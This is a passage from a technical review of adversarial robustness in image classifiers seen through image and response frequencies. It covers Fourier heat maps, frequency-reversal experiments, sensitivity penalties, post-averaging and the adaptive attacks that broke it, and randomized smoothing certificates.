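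For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues set the wave's norm $v$ to 4. In a colour channel of 32 × 32 pixels, this wave changes the pixels by a root-mean-square of 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the common attack limit. If the channel's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, the wave has about 39% as much energy as the channel's variation. A heat map therefore measures the response to strong, visible stripes, and a network that does well on it can still have adversarial examples.

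Yin and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet made many errors on images perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added Gaussian noise each made the same design far more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the very lowest ones. When random noise was confined to a small square of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others. On ImageNet, adding some waves with a norm of 15.7, or about 18 brightness steps per pixel, cut a ResNet-50's accuracy to below 30%.

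Heat maps remain a common test of robustness. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), for example, averages the loss of performance over all frequencies to compare networks with most of their weights removed. But an average can hide losses in particular bands. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), a training schedule that starts with coarse image content lowered the error over much of the heat map but raised it at middle-to-high frequencies.

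### Useful information at both ends of the spectrum

Yin and colleagues suggest that networks lack robustness simply because ordinary training does not encourage it. They cite an experiment with a version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel revealed the label. A network can learn to classify these images perfectly using that pixel, but its accuracy falls when the pixel is removed.

Photographs contain less obvious clues of the same kind. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images to find out how much information different frequencies carry. Accuracy was still above 30% when the images had so little fine detail left that they looked like blobs of colour. It was about 50% when only fine detail was left, so faint that a person could hardly see anything. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

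The training and test images went through the same filter, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the result gives a better idea of how useful the fine detail is. It doesn't mean that fine detail is more useful than coarse content, because the two filters removed different amounts of information. Across a range of filters, accuracy fell much faster when Yin and colleagues removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

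### What noise training gains and loses

If low and high frequencies are both useful, training could make a network rely more on one or the other. Yin and colleagues looked for the effects of this on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of CIFAR-10 test images corrupted in 15 ways, each at five strengths. Fog and changes of contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Random noise and blur affect high frequencies more, relative to how much of each frequency photographs contain.

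The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Two of the networks had a fixed filter in front of them during both training and testing.

| Training | No damage | All 15 kinds | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 77% | 68% | 57% | 90% | 82% |
| Gaussian noise | 94% | 83% | 92% | 80% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 81% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
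| Low frequencies only | 92% | 83% | 74% | 88% | 82% | 69% |
| High frequencies only | 94% | 68% | 54% | 47% | 88% | 78% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 86% | 78% | 76% | 95% | 95% |

Gaussian noise training raised average accuracy from 77% to 83% but lowered accuracy on contrast changes from 82% to 57%. Adversarial training and the low-pass filter also improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast changes. The filter is informative because it can only make a network rely on lower frequencies, and it produced the same pattern of gains and losses as the two training methods.

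The high-pass filter lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy on every type of image corruption, and most of all on high-frequency corruptions. On ImageNet, a much milder high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast changes from 44% to 49%, but lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%.

Plain averages overstate how well networks that rely on low frequencies handle damage. A common alternative divides each network's error on each kind of damage by the ordinary network's error, then averages the ratios. By this measure, Gaussian noise training reduced errors by only 2%, and adversarial training increased them by 8%. The ordinary network made very few errors on some kinds of damage, such as brightness changes. There, adversarial training raised the error from 5% to 13%.

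AutoAugment, which trains a network on a learned mixture of image transformations, did best by both measures. It improved accuracy on every kind of damage except pixelation. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast transformations, so its gains on those two kinds of damage didn't come from training on them. Yin and colleagues conclude that varied training images can reduce the trade-off between frequencies, though AutoAugment's heat map showed that it still did worse than ordinary training at some frequencies.

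One experiment went against the frequency explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added "fog noise", which they designed to have the same average strength at each frequency as the changes fog makes to an image. The heat map showed that the network was more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their content at low frequencies. Fog noise also copies only the strength of each wave in fog. It places the waves' crests at random, whereas real fog forms coherent patches and its effect depends on the picture underneath. A network can therefore need to handle two kinds of damage differently even if they have the same spectrum.

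### One network design, three datasets

Yin and colleagues also averaged the spectra of successful PGD perturbations. For an ordinary network, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies, so they had relatively more high-frequency content than photographs do. For an adversarially trained network, they were mostly low-frequency and resembled the spectrum of photographs. Yin and colleagues caution that such spectra depend on how the attack works. A network can also be vulnerable at frequencies that a particular attack doesn't use. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that attacks confined to either low or high frequencies succeed against models that process images and text.

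The shift towards low frequencies led to a common belief that adversarial examples are a high-frequency phenomenon that adversarial training corrects. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this belief arose because too many experiments used CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, and computed the gradient of each network's top score with respect to the input, at the attacked image, during a PGD attack. They then converted this gradient to frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform but uses only cosine waves.

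On CIFAR-10, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies after ordinary training and at lower ones after adversarial training. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, it was strongest at low and middle frequencies even after ordinary training, and adversarial training concentrated it further in that range. Attacks confined to single frequencies showed the same pattern. Maiya and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are neither a high- nor a low-frequency phenomenon and that the vulnerable frequencies depend on the dataset.

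The datasets differ in image size as well as content, so the researchers also trained networks on shrunken TinyImageNet and ImageNet images, and found similar behaviour. The pattern also held for L2 attacks and for VGG-16, another convolutional network. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that PGD perturbations against an ordinary ImageNet network had less high-frequency content than those against its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

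Maiya and colleagues also measured how much accuracy on each dataset depends on learning particular frequencies. During training they deleted a random share of the frequencies in one quarter of the spectrum, then tested the networks on complete images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. The networks whose accuracy depended most on low frequencies were also the most sensitive to them, as measured by their gradients.

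In another set of experiments, they adversarially trained 64 networks for each dataset, restricting the perturbations for each network to a single frequency. Each network resisted attacks at the frequency it had trained on. Those trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, more so than those trained on low ones.

This result is compatible with that of Yin and colleagues, although Maiya and colleagues present it as a contradiction. They say Yin and colleagues claimed that low-frequency training doesn't protect against low frequencies. But the network that Yin and colleagues trained on fog noise became more robust to low-frequency waves. It failed on fog itself, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

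The best frequencies for adversarial training also depended on the dataset. When Maiya and colleagues shifted the training perturbations towards low frequencies, robustness on TinyImageNet and ImageNet increased, but accuracy on ordinary images fell. On ImageNet, however, robustness dropped steeply once the low frequencies had 90% of the weight. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell sharply, as one would expect if high frequencies matter more there.

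### Swapping the high and low frequencies

Comparing datasets leaves some doubt about the cause, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in many ways besides their spectra. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, used the same images but rearranged their frequencies. They measured sensitivity by the margin, here the L2 norm of the smallest change within a chosen frequency band that alters the predicted label. A small margin means high sensitivity.

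The first experiment used artificial data with 100 input dimensions, in which the two classes differed along one direction and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers had a median margin of 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 in the other 99. A linear classifier had almost the same margin along the informative direction, but 38.3 in the others. Both models had learned to depend mainly on the informative direction, but the deep network remained more sensitive to the noise.

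On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were roughly equal across the spectrum. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, so that coarse shapes became fine texture and vice versa, and trained the same architectures on the result. The margins on MNIST and ImageNet also reversed, though not exactly. The margins on CIFAR-10 changed little because they had been nearly equal to start with.

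The clearest evidence for the data view is that reversing the images changed the margins. If convolution alone determined the vulnerable frequencies, the margins would have stayed the same.

Filtering had a similar effect. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the lowest quarter of the frequency components in the CIFAR-10 training images. A DenseNet-121 trained on these images had very large margins at the missing frequencies and still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% after ordinary training. A few extra passes over the filtered images made an already trained network equally insensitive to those frequencies.

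A network can lose and regain its sensitivity to high frequencies as its training data changes. One network trained on a mixture of low-frequency and high-frequency CIFAR-10 images classified 57% of the high-frequency test images correctly. After further training on the low-frequency images alone, this accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level, and the margins at high frequencies grew. Training on the mixture again raised the accuracy to 59%. The network had lost its high-frequency sensitivity even though keeping it would not have harmed performance on the low-frequency images.

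For a frequency to be vulnerable, it must carry information about the label and the network must have learned to rely on it instead of on the alternatives. A ResNet-18 trained only on the high frequencies of MNIST reached 98.7% accuracy, so those frequencies are highly informative. Yet a network trained on complete digits hardly uses them and has large margins there. Which frequencies a network relies on may depend on the strength of each pattern, the design of the network or the course of training.

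Adversarial training increased the margins most at high frequencies in all three datasets, although in CIFAR-10 the perturbations used during training were mostly low-frequency. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this with a second artificial dataset, which a network could separate in two ways. Shifting the training points slightly along one direction made the network switch from one solution to the other, which changed its margins in a perpendicular direction. Training on slightly altered images could likewise make a network stop using fine detail, even if the alterations are coarse.

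### Frequencies that networks use and frequencies that attacks change

If the data view is right, attacks should target the frequencies a network relies on. Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, compared the targeted frequencies with the relied-on ones, image by image. For each correctly classified image, they multiplied every Fourier coefficient by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, then brought as many of these numbers as possible close to zero while keeping the classification correct. The remaining frequencies form a map of what the network needs to classify the image correctly. They made a second map from the adversarial version of the image, preserving the wrong label instead.

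For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the two maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.49 under three attacks, where 1 would mean they were proportional. A measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave correlations between 0.60 and 0.66. The results were similar for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ten ImageNet classes.

These figures are hard to interpret. The maps have no negative entries, so even unrelated maps have some similarity. For example, two maps that each keep a random half of the frequencies would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The original and adversarial images are also nearly identical, which may be why their maps resemble each other. The similarity varied greatly from image to image, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 on CIFAR-10.

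Basile and colleagues also trained one map per class to undo attacks. The network classifies the image, the map for the predicted class filters it, and the network classifies the filtered image. With maps trained on PGD examples, accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 54%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92% to 74%. The attacks targeted only the original network, and Basile and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the maps might defeat the whole system.

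A simpler reason to expect attacks to follow a network's sensitivity comes from Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*. PGD moves an image along the gradient of the loss, so the spectrum of its perturbations should resemble the spectrum of the gradient. They use the latter to define a network's Fourier sensitivity. If $F(u,v)$ is the Fourier transform of the loss gradient, the sensitivity at distance $k$ from zero frequency is

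$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|F(u,v)|^2},$$

where $r(u,v)$ is the distance of $(u,v)$ from zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. Averaging over many images gives a profile of the network. For the checkerboard classifier in the first section, the gradient is a checkerboard at every image, so $P_{23}=1$ and all the other values are zero.

The profile of ordinary networks peaked at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, at low frequencies on SVHN and in the middle of the spectrum on ImageNet. Training on noisy or heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images moved the profile towards low frequencies, as did adversarial training on every dataset. The spectra of PGD perturbations closely followed these profiles.

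Part of the CIFAR-10 peak comes from how the spectrum is defined. The number of Fourier coefficients at distance $k$ grows roughly in proportion to $k$, so a gradient with equal energy in every coefficient would also appear to peak at high frequencies. This may be why Yin and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 perturbations as evenly spread while Krishnamachari and colleagues describe the sensitivity as high-frequency. This effect can't explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because their images are the same size.

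### Setting the sensitivity directly

Since $P_k$ depends smoothly on the network's weights, training can control it. Krishnamachari and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for sensitivity at unwanted frequencies. For images $N$ pixels wide, the version that favours low frequencies minimises

$$L+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k,$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Other versions favour middle or high frequencies, or spread the sensitivity evenly. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images, complete and with only the frequencies up to a given distance.

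| Training | Complete images | Up to 11 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 18.6% |
| Favouring low frequencies | 87.1% | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Favouring middle frequencies | 90.6% | 86.3% | 46.2% |
| Favouring high frequencies | 93.5% | 76.4% | 25.1% |
| Spread evenly | 87.9% | 85.0% | 45.0% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 80.2% | 67.5% |

The low-frequency penalty lowered accuracy on complete images by 7.8 points and raised it by almost 60 points on the most heavily filtered ones. It also raised the average accuracy under single waves with a norm of 4 from 31.5% to 47.5%, but the middle-frequency penalty raised it more, to 54.3%. On 25 ImageNet classes, spreading the sensitivity evenly improved accuracy on ordinary images from 84.6% to 88.5% and on foggy ones from 44.6% to 59.7%.

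These networks had the same design and training images, yet their sensitivities differed greatly. A network can be accurate on CIFAR-10 while relying mainly on middle or high frequencies, so the data alone don't determine which frequencies are vulnerable. This supports the part of the view about training.

Krishnamachari and colleagues report the spectra of attacks on these networks but not the networks' accuracy under attack. The penalty wouldn't necessarily make a network harder to fool, because $P_k$ measures only how the gradient's energy is divided among frequencies. Making the gradient ten times as long would leave every $P_k$ unchanged.

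Shao and colleagues found that training on scrambled images made networks at best modestly more robust to attacks. When they scrambled both of the bands that had looked most promising, below 3.5 cycles per image and from 28 to 56, the networks became less robust than ordinary ones. Scrambling only the lowest band reduced robustness more than scrambling only the 28-to-56-cycle band. Filtering the training images, a more common method, gave no benefit.

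Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, argues that L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, has a similar influence. Lu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty and measured the energy of the highest frequencies in their filters. During training, this energy grew to about 5.5 times its starting value without the penalty, but only 2.4 times with it. The penalty also raised accuracy from 92.0% to 94.5%. The penalised network did better by more than six points on low-resolution images but did worse on images with Gaussian noise.

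The measurement doesn't establish Lu's conclusion that the penalty acts as a low-pass filter. An L2 penalty shrinks weights generally, and halving every weight in a filter would cut its high-frequency energy to a quarter without changing its relative response to different frequencies. The weakness to noise is also unexpected, since the networks that relied on low frequencies in Yin and colleagues' experiments withstood noise better than ordinary ones. In a further test, the penalty made a small network fit the fast waves in a sum of sines less well than the slow ones, but this result concerns response frequency.

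### Same images, different networks

The strongest evidence for the data view comes from experiments that change the images but keep the network's design the same. Maiya et al. and Ortiz-Jiménez et al. found that different designs behave alike on the same data, but they compared only convolutional networks, so this finding may not hold for networks without convolution.

Experiments that keep the images the same but change the network's design do find differences in the vulnerable frequencies. The previous section gave two examples, the effect of small shared filters and the lower vulnerable frequencies of transformers. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* reports that transformers were vulnerable at lower frequencies than convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, under four attacks. The weakness of convolutional networks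 at middle and high frequencies on Tiny ImageNet is hard to reconcile with the finding by Maiya and colleagues that sensitivity was greatest at low and middle frequencies. However, one study filtered finished adversarial examples, and the other analysed gradients.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also found differences among ImageNet networks, but not the same ones. Their vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. Most of the common convolutional designs were sensitive to similar frequencies. The networks were pretrained models from a public collection, so differences in training may have contributed to the differences in sensitivity.

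Even among convolutional networks, the design affects how much a network depends on fine detail. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested three networks that, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, classified between 89% and 93% of complete images correctly. On images with only the lowest quarter of the frequency components, VGG-19 classified 61% correctly, ResNet-18 47% and DenseNet-121 27%.

The reversed images can be used to compare the two influences. Reversing the order of the frequencies rotates or reflects the input space. A fully connected network whose starting weights are drawn from the same normal distribution has no preferred directions in that space. With ordinary gradient descent, it would on average learn the reversed images exactly as well as the originals, and its margins would be the same but with the frequencies in reverse order. If a convolutional network's margins consistently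 differ from this pattern, the cause must be the network's design or some other part of training that treats neighbouring pixels specially, such as random cropping.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the margins did not always follow the data, but on MNIST and ImageNet they mostly did. Training on the reversed images hardly changed accuracy on MNIST and lowered it by 1.4 to 2 points in the three CIFAR-10 networks. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 on ImageNet fell from 76.2% to 68.1%, though its training on reversed images stopped after 68 of the planned 90 passes through the data. In these experiments, the data influenced where the networks were vulnerable more than convolution did, although convolution made the original arrangement of frequencies somewhat easier to learn.

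## Does smoothing the network's function make it robust?

If fast oscillations in a network's output cause adversarial examples, removing the oscillations should make the network robust. Lin and colleagues proposed doing this with a method they call post-averaging. Their initial results looked excellent, but later attacks defeated the method. A related technique, randomized smoothing, gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness, though only against small changes to the input. In this section, "frequency" means response frequency unless stated otherwise.

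### Averaging as a filter

Post-averaging replaces the network's output at each input with its average over nearby inputs. A slow wave hardly changes across the neighbourhood, so its average is close to its value at the centre. A fast wave has many crests and troughs there, and they cancel. Averaging therefore multiplies the network's spectrum by a factor that shrinks as frequency grows. For a ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions, the factor at frequency $\boldsymbol\omega$ is

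$$\Gamma\!\left(\tfrac n2+1\right)\left(\frac{2}{r\|\boldsymbol\omega\|}\right)^{n/2}J_{n/2}(r\|\boldsymbol\omega\|),$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions and $J_{n/2}$ is a Bessel function, a kind of decaying wave. With one input, the factor is $\sin(r\omega)/(r\omega)$. It equals 1 at frequency zero in any number of dimensions, because averaging leaves a constant unchanged. The formula that Lin and colleagues print is too small by a factor of $(2\pi)^{n/2}$. With one input, it would turn the constant 1 into about 0.4. The error doesn't affect the rate of decay.

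Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate gives a simpler factor:

$$e^{-\sigma^2\|\boldsymbol\omega\|^2/2}.$$

This kind of filtering can make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. Suppose a classifier's label depends on the sign of the score $t+0.5\sin(100t)$, where $t$ is its only input. The score is about −0.19 at $t=0.30$ and 0.11 at $t=0.31$, so a step of 0.01 flips the label. Gaussian averaging with $\sigma=0.05$ multiplies the sine term by about 0.000004 and leaves the $t$ term unchanged, so the label then changes only near $t=0$.

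Smoothing does not improve the robustness of the classifier in the first section whose score was a sine of the image's mean brightness. That score is a single wave with a frequency of 9.8. Averaging with $\sigma=0.25$ reduces its amplitude to a twentieth, and shrinks the gradient and the margin by the same factor. The sign of the score stays the same at every image, so the same small changes still flip the label. Smoothing can help only if a lower-frequency part of the score already gives the right answer.

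### What post-averaging recovered

Lin and colleagues tested post-averaging on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a VGG16 network that they did not retrain. Nobody can compute the average over a ball exactly for such a network, so they estimated it from 361 points. These were the image itself and the points 10, 20 and 30 units away from it, both ways, along each of 60 random directions.

The table shows how often the network's first answer was correct. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are attacks that look for the smallest change to the input that fools the network. In the last column, the attacker had to push the correct label out of the network's top five answers, not just out of first place.

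| Attack | No defence | Post-averaging | Post-averaging, top-five attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | about 72% | about 72% |
| FGSM | 2.2% | 69.6% | 34.4% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 70.5% | 31.7% |
| DeepFool | 1.2% | 70.5% | 50.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.1% | 70.6% | 32.1% |

Under the ordinary attacks, post-averaging restored the correct label for about 95% of the adversarial images. In a later abstract that also covers CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues report a range of 80% to 96%, with a loss of less than two percent in accuracy on ordinary images. ICLR rejected the paper in 2020, although at least one bibliography lists it in that year's proceedings. The reviewers gave it scores of 6, 3 and 1, according to review data collected by Ecosyste.ms.

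All these attacks targeted the original VGG16 and did not account for the averaging. The results therefore show that adversarial images made for one function often fail against a smoothed version of it, but not whether other images, just as close to the originals, would fool the smoothed version.

The last column suggests that the ordinary attacks failed because they stopped as soon as the label changed. That left the image just across the decision boundary, where a slight change to the function can bring the correct label back. The top-five attacks pushed images further across. Post-averaging still returned the correct label to the top five for at least 95% of these images, but often not to first place.

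The number of samples also seems to matter less than one would expect from a filter. Averaging over $N$ scattered points leaves roughly $1/\sqrt N$ of a fast wave's amplitude, which is about 5% for the 361 points from 60 directions and 16% for the 37 points from six. Yet the share of FGSM images recovered was 93.6% with 60 directions and 93.5% with six.

Methods that have little to do with response frequency worked about as well. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared random noise with several kinds of image compression, including one that reduces the number of colours. Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, each method could restore accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The results depended more on how much a method altered the image than on the kind of alteration.

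Dziedzic and Krishnan explain the recovery by the instability of adversarial images. They measured the gradient and curvature of the network's confidence and found that, for some attacks, both were larger around adversarial images than around ordinary ones. A slowly varying classifier would behave similarly, so this pattern need not be a sign of fast oscillation. For example, if a standard S-shaped curve turns a linear score into a probability $p$, the curve's slope is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The slope is about 25 times as large at the decision boundary, where $p=0.5$, as at $p=0.99$.

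### How far the averaging reaches

A ball of radius 30 sounds large compared with an attack, which at the usual limit of 8/255 moves a 224 × 224 colour image a distance of only about 12. But a random step of length 30 is spread over all 150,528 dimensions, and very little of it lies along any particular one. For points drawn evenly from the ball, the standard deviation along any single direction is

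$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{n+2}}=\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}530}}\approx0.077.$$

The adversarial perturbation is about 157 times this length. The adversarial image is less than half a radius from the original, but the balls around the two images share less than one part in $10^{1300}$ of their volume. Averaging around the adversarial image therefore uses almost entirely different points from averaging around the original.

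In this many dimensions, averaging over the ball multiplies a wave's amplitude by almost the same factor as Gaussian averaging with $\sigma=0.077$, except at extremely high frequencies, where both factors are negligible. The table gives the share of the amplitude that remains after averaging.

| Distance over which the wave repeats | $\sigma=0.077$ | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
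| 0.1 | 0.001% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 89% | 29% | 0% |
| 3 | 99% | 87% | 11% |
| 24 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 97% |

A wave that repeats every 24 units goes from crest to trough over the length of the attack. Post-averaging leaves this wave almost unchanged, and much stronger noise would too. Post-averaging removes only waves that complete dozens of cycles along the attacker's path.

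These figures assume that the radius and the attack use the same pixel scale, from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues use that scale in their theory but don't say which scale they use for the radius in their experiments. VGG16 normally receives standardised pixel values, which are the original values shifted and divided by about 0.225. If the radius is measured on the standardised scale, the spread is 0.017 on the original scale, and the attack is about 700 times as long.

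Lin and colleagues also tried sampling along directions perpendicular to nearby region boundaries, which they estimated from the network's last three layers. With a radius of 4, this recovered 87% of FGSM images, compared with 66% for random directions. A short random step barely moves the image perpendicular to the boundaries, which is consistent with this difference. With a radius of 30, random directions did better, recovering 94% compared with 84% for the perpendicular ones. At that radius, the perpendicular directions also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 68%.

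### Attacks on the smoothed network

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. The attacker can average over the defence's random choices, approximate a gradient if the defence doesn't supply a useful one, or use no gradients and rely only on the defended network's outputs.

*Square Attack* (2019) introduces an attack of the last kind, which tries random changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. The paper tests it on post-averaging with 15 directions and a radius of 6 for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet. Under PGD, the defended networks had kept accuracies of 88.4% and 76.1%, but the new attack reduced these to 15.8% and 0.4%. PGD had overestimated the networks' robustness because it is weak against this defence.

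Other defences that alter the input have failed in the same way. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that a network defended by compression had accuracy as high as 50% when the attack ignored the compression, but 0% when the attack accounted for it. The attacker didn't need to know the exact defence. Adversarial images designed to withstand one kind of random noise reduced the accuracy of a network defended by another kind, Gaussian noise, to 23.8%.

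*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (NeurIPS 2020) broke 13 recent defences of various kinds. Most added no robustness, and simple attacks were often enough to break them. One defence that chose at random among 25 image transformations lasted about three years before researchers broke it.

Noise helped more when the network had trained with it. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's comparison, the best results came from adding noise before every convolutional layer during both training and use. This network's accuracy was only about 10% lower under an attack that averaged over the noise than under ordinary PGD. These results cover only particular attacks, and a better attack could lower the accuracy further.

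### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids this uncertainty because it comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can succeed. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy, and return the most common answer instead of averaging the scores.

Voting is also a low-pass filter. Each class's share of the vote is the Gaussian average of a function that is 1 wherever the network gives that answer and 0 elsewhere. Averaging multiplies the function's spectrum by $e^{-\sigma^2\|\boldsymbol\omega\|^2/2}$, so the vote share changes gradually across decision boundaries, where the original function jumps. If a function never exceeds $M$ in size, the gradient of its Gaussian average is at most about $0.8M/\sigma$. This limit on steepness is similar to Bernstein's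 bound for bandlimited functions, even though the average isn't strictly bandlimited.

Cohen and colleagues obtain a sharper guarantee by working out the worst possible case. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. An attacker who changes the image by $\boldsymbol\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of copies. The shift does most harm if the network's errors all lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\boldsymbol\delta$. The share of correct votes then falls to

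$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\boldsymbol\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The correct answer keeps its majority as long as the change is shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With more classes, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ is the vote share of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. No change with an L2 norm below 0.64 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. If the winner had 99% of the vote and the runner-up 1%, the radius would be 1.16.

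The proof holds for any network, whatever its size. It requires the true vote shares, which Cohen and colleagues estimated by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and 100,000 more to find a lower limit on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close.

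The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that get a correct answer and a certificate of at least the given radius. The last column shows how much each pixel value changes when a change whose length equals the radius is spread evenly over all of them.

| L2 radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Change per pixel value |
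|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 steps of 255 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 steps |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% | 2 steps |

Cohen and colleagues also report 19% at a radius of 2 and list the noise level as $\sigma=0.5$. That can't be right, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9. The 19% probably belongs to $\sigma=1$.

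*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes later work that improved on these 2019 figures, obtaining larger radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training. It also covers noise distributions that certify regions of other shapes, and several results on the method's limits.

The changes that smoothing can certify against are much smaller than the usual attack, which has length 12. Certifying against a change of that length would require $\sigma$ to be at least 3.2 with 100,000 noisy copies. The network would have to give nearly the same answer every time under noise with a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white.

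Higher resolution does not close this gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can tolerate about four times as much noise, and its certified radius is four times as long. But the length of an 8-step attack also grows fourfold, so the certified change per pixel stays the same.

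### What smoothing implies about the cause

With randomized smoothing, a classifier can be provably robust to small changes in its input without the strict bandlimiting that Lin and colleagues thought necessary. Smoothing multiplies the function's Fourier transform by a Gaussian, which is never exactly zero, so it doesn't completely remove any frequency.

The filter doesn't produce this robustness alone, because the smoothed classifier is reliably wrong if the network misclassifies most of the noisy copies. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ moves a 224 × 224 photograph a distance of about 194, to inputs unlike any that an ordinary network was trained on. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the network on noisy images. Later researchers got a similar effect by placing a denoiser in front of an already trained network, and found that smoothing the network without one worked poorly.

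Smoothing also doesn't make the linear checkerboard classifier, the simplest vulnerable one, any more robust. An image with a score of 10 is about 0.31 from the decision boundary. With $\sigma=0.25$, its predicted class gets 89% of the vote, and the certified radius is $0.25\times1.25\approx0.31$. With $\sigma=1$, the class gets only 62%, and the radius is again 0.31. Cohen and colleagues prove that the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary for every linear classifier with two classes. Their worst case is also a linear classifier, so the hardest network for smoothing to protect is one whose score doesn't oscillate.

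The success of *Square Attack* suggests that slow variation also matters in real networks. On the 0-to-1 scale, exact post-averaging with a radius of 30 would remove more than half the amplitude of any wave that repeats within about 0.4 units. The sampled version, which uses 91 points, leaves about a tenth of the amplitude of the fastest waves. The attack still reduced accuracy on ImageNet almost to zero. Fast waves could explain this only if they still outweighed the rest of the score after being reduced roughly tenfold.

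This is even harder to reconcile with the view that tiny unlearned regions cause adversarial examples. The 91 points are the image itself and 90 others at distances of 10, 20 and 30 from it, so a tiny region could contain at most one of them. An attack on the average moves all the points by the same amount. If their outputs changed in unrelated ways, most of the changes would cancel out unless a few were enormous. An attack can flip the average's label much more easily if the score falls at most of the points together, which means that the score has a similar slope in the attacker's direction across many separate regions.

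## Is vulnerability confined to high image frequencies?

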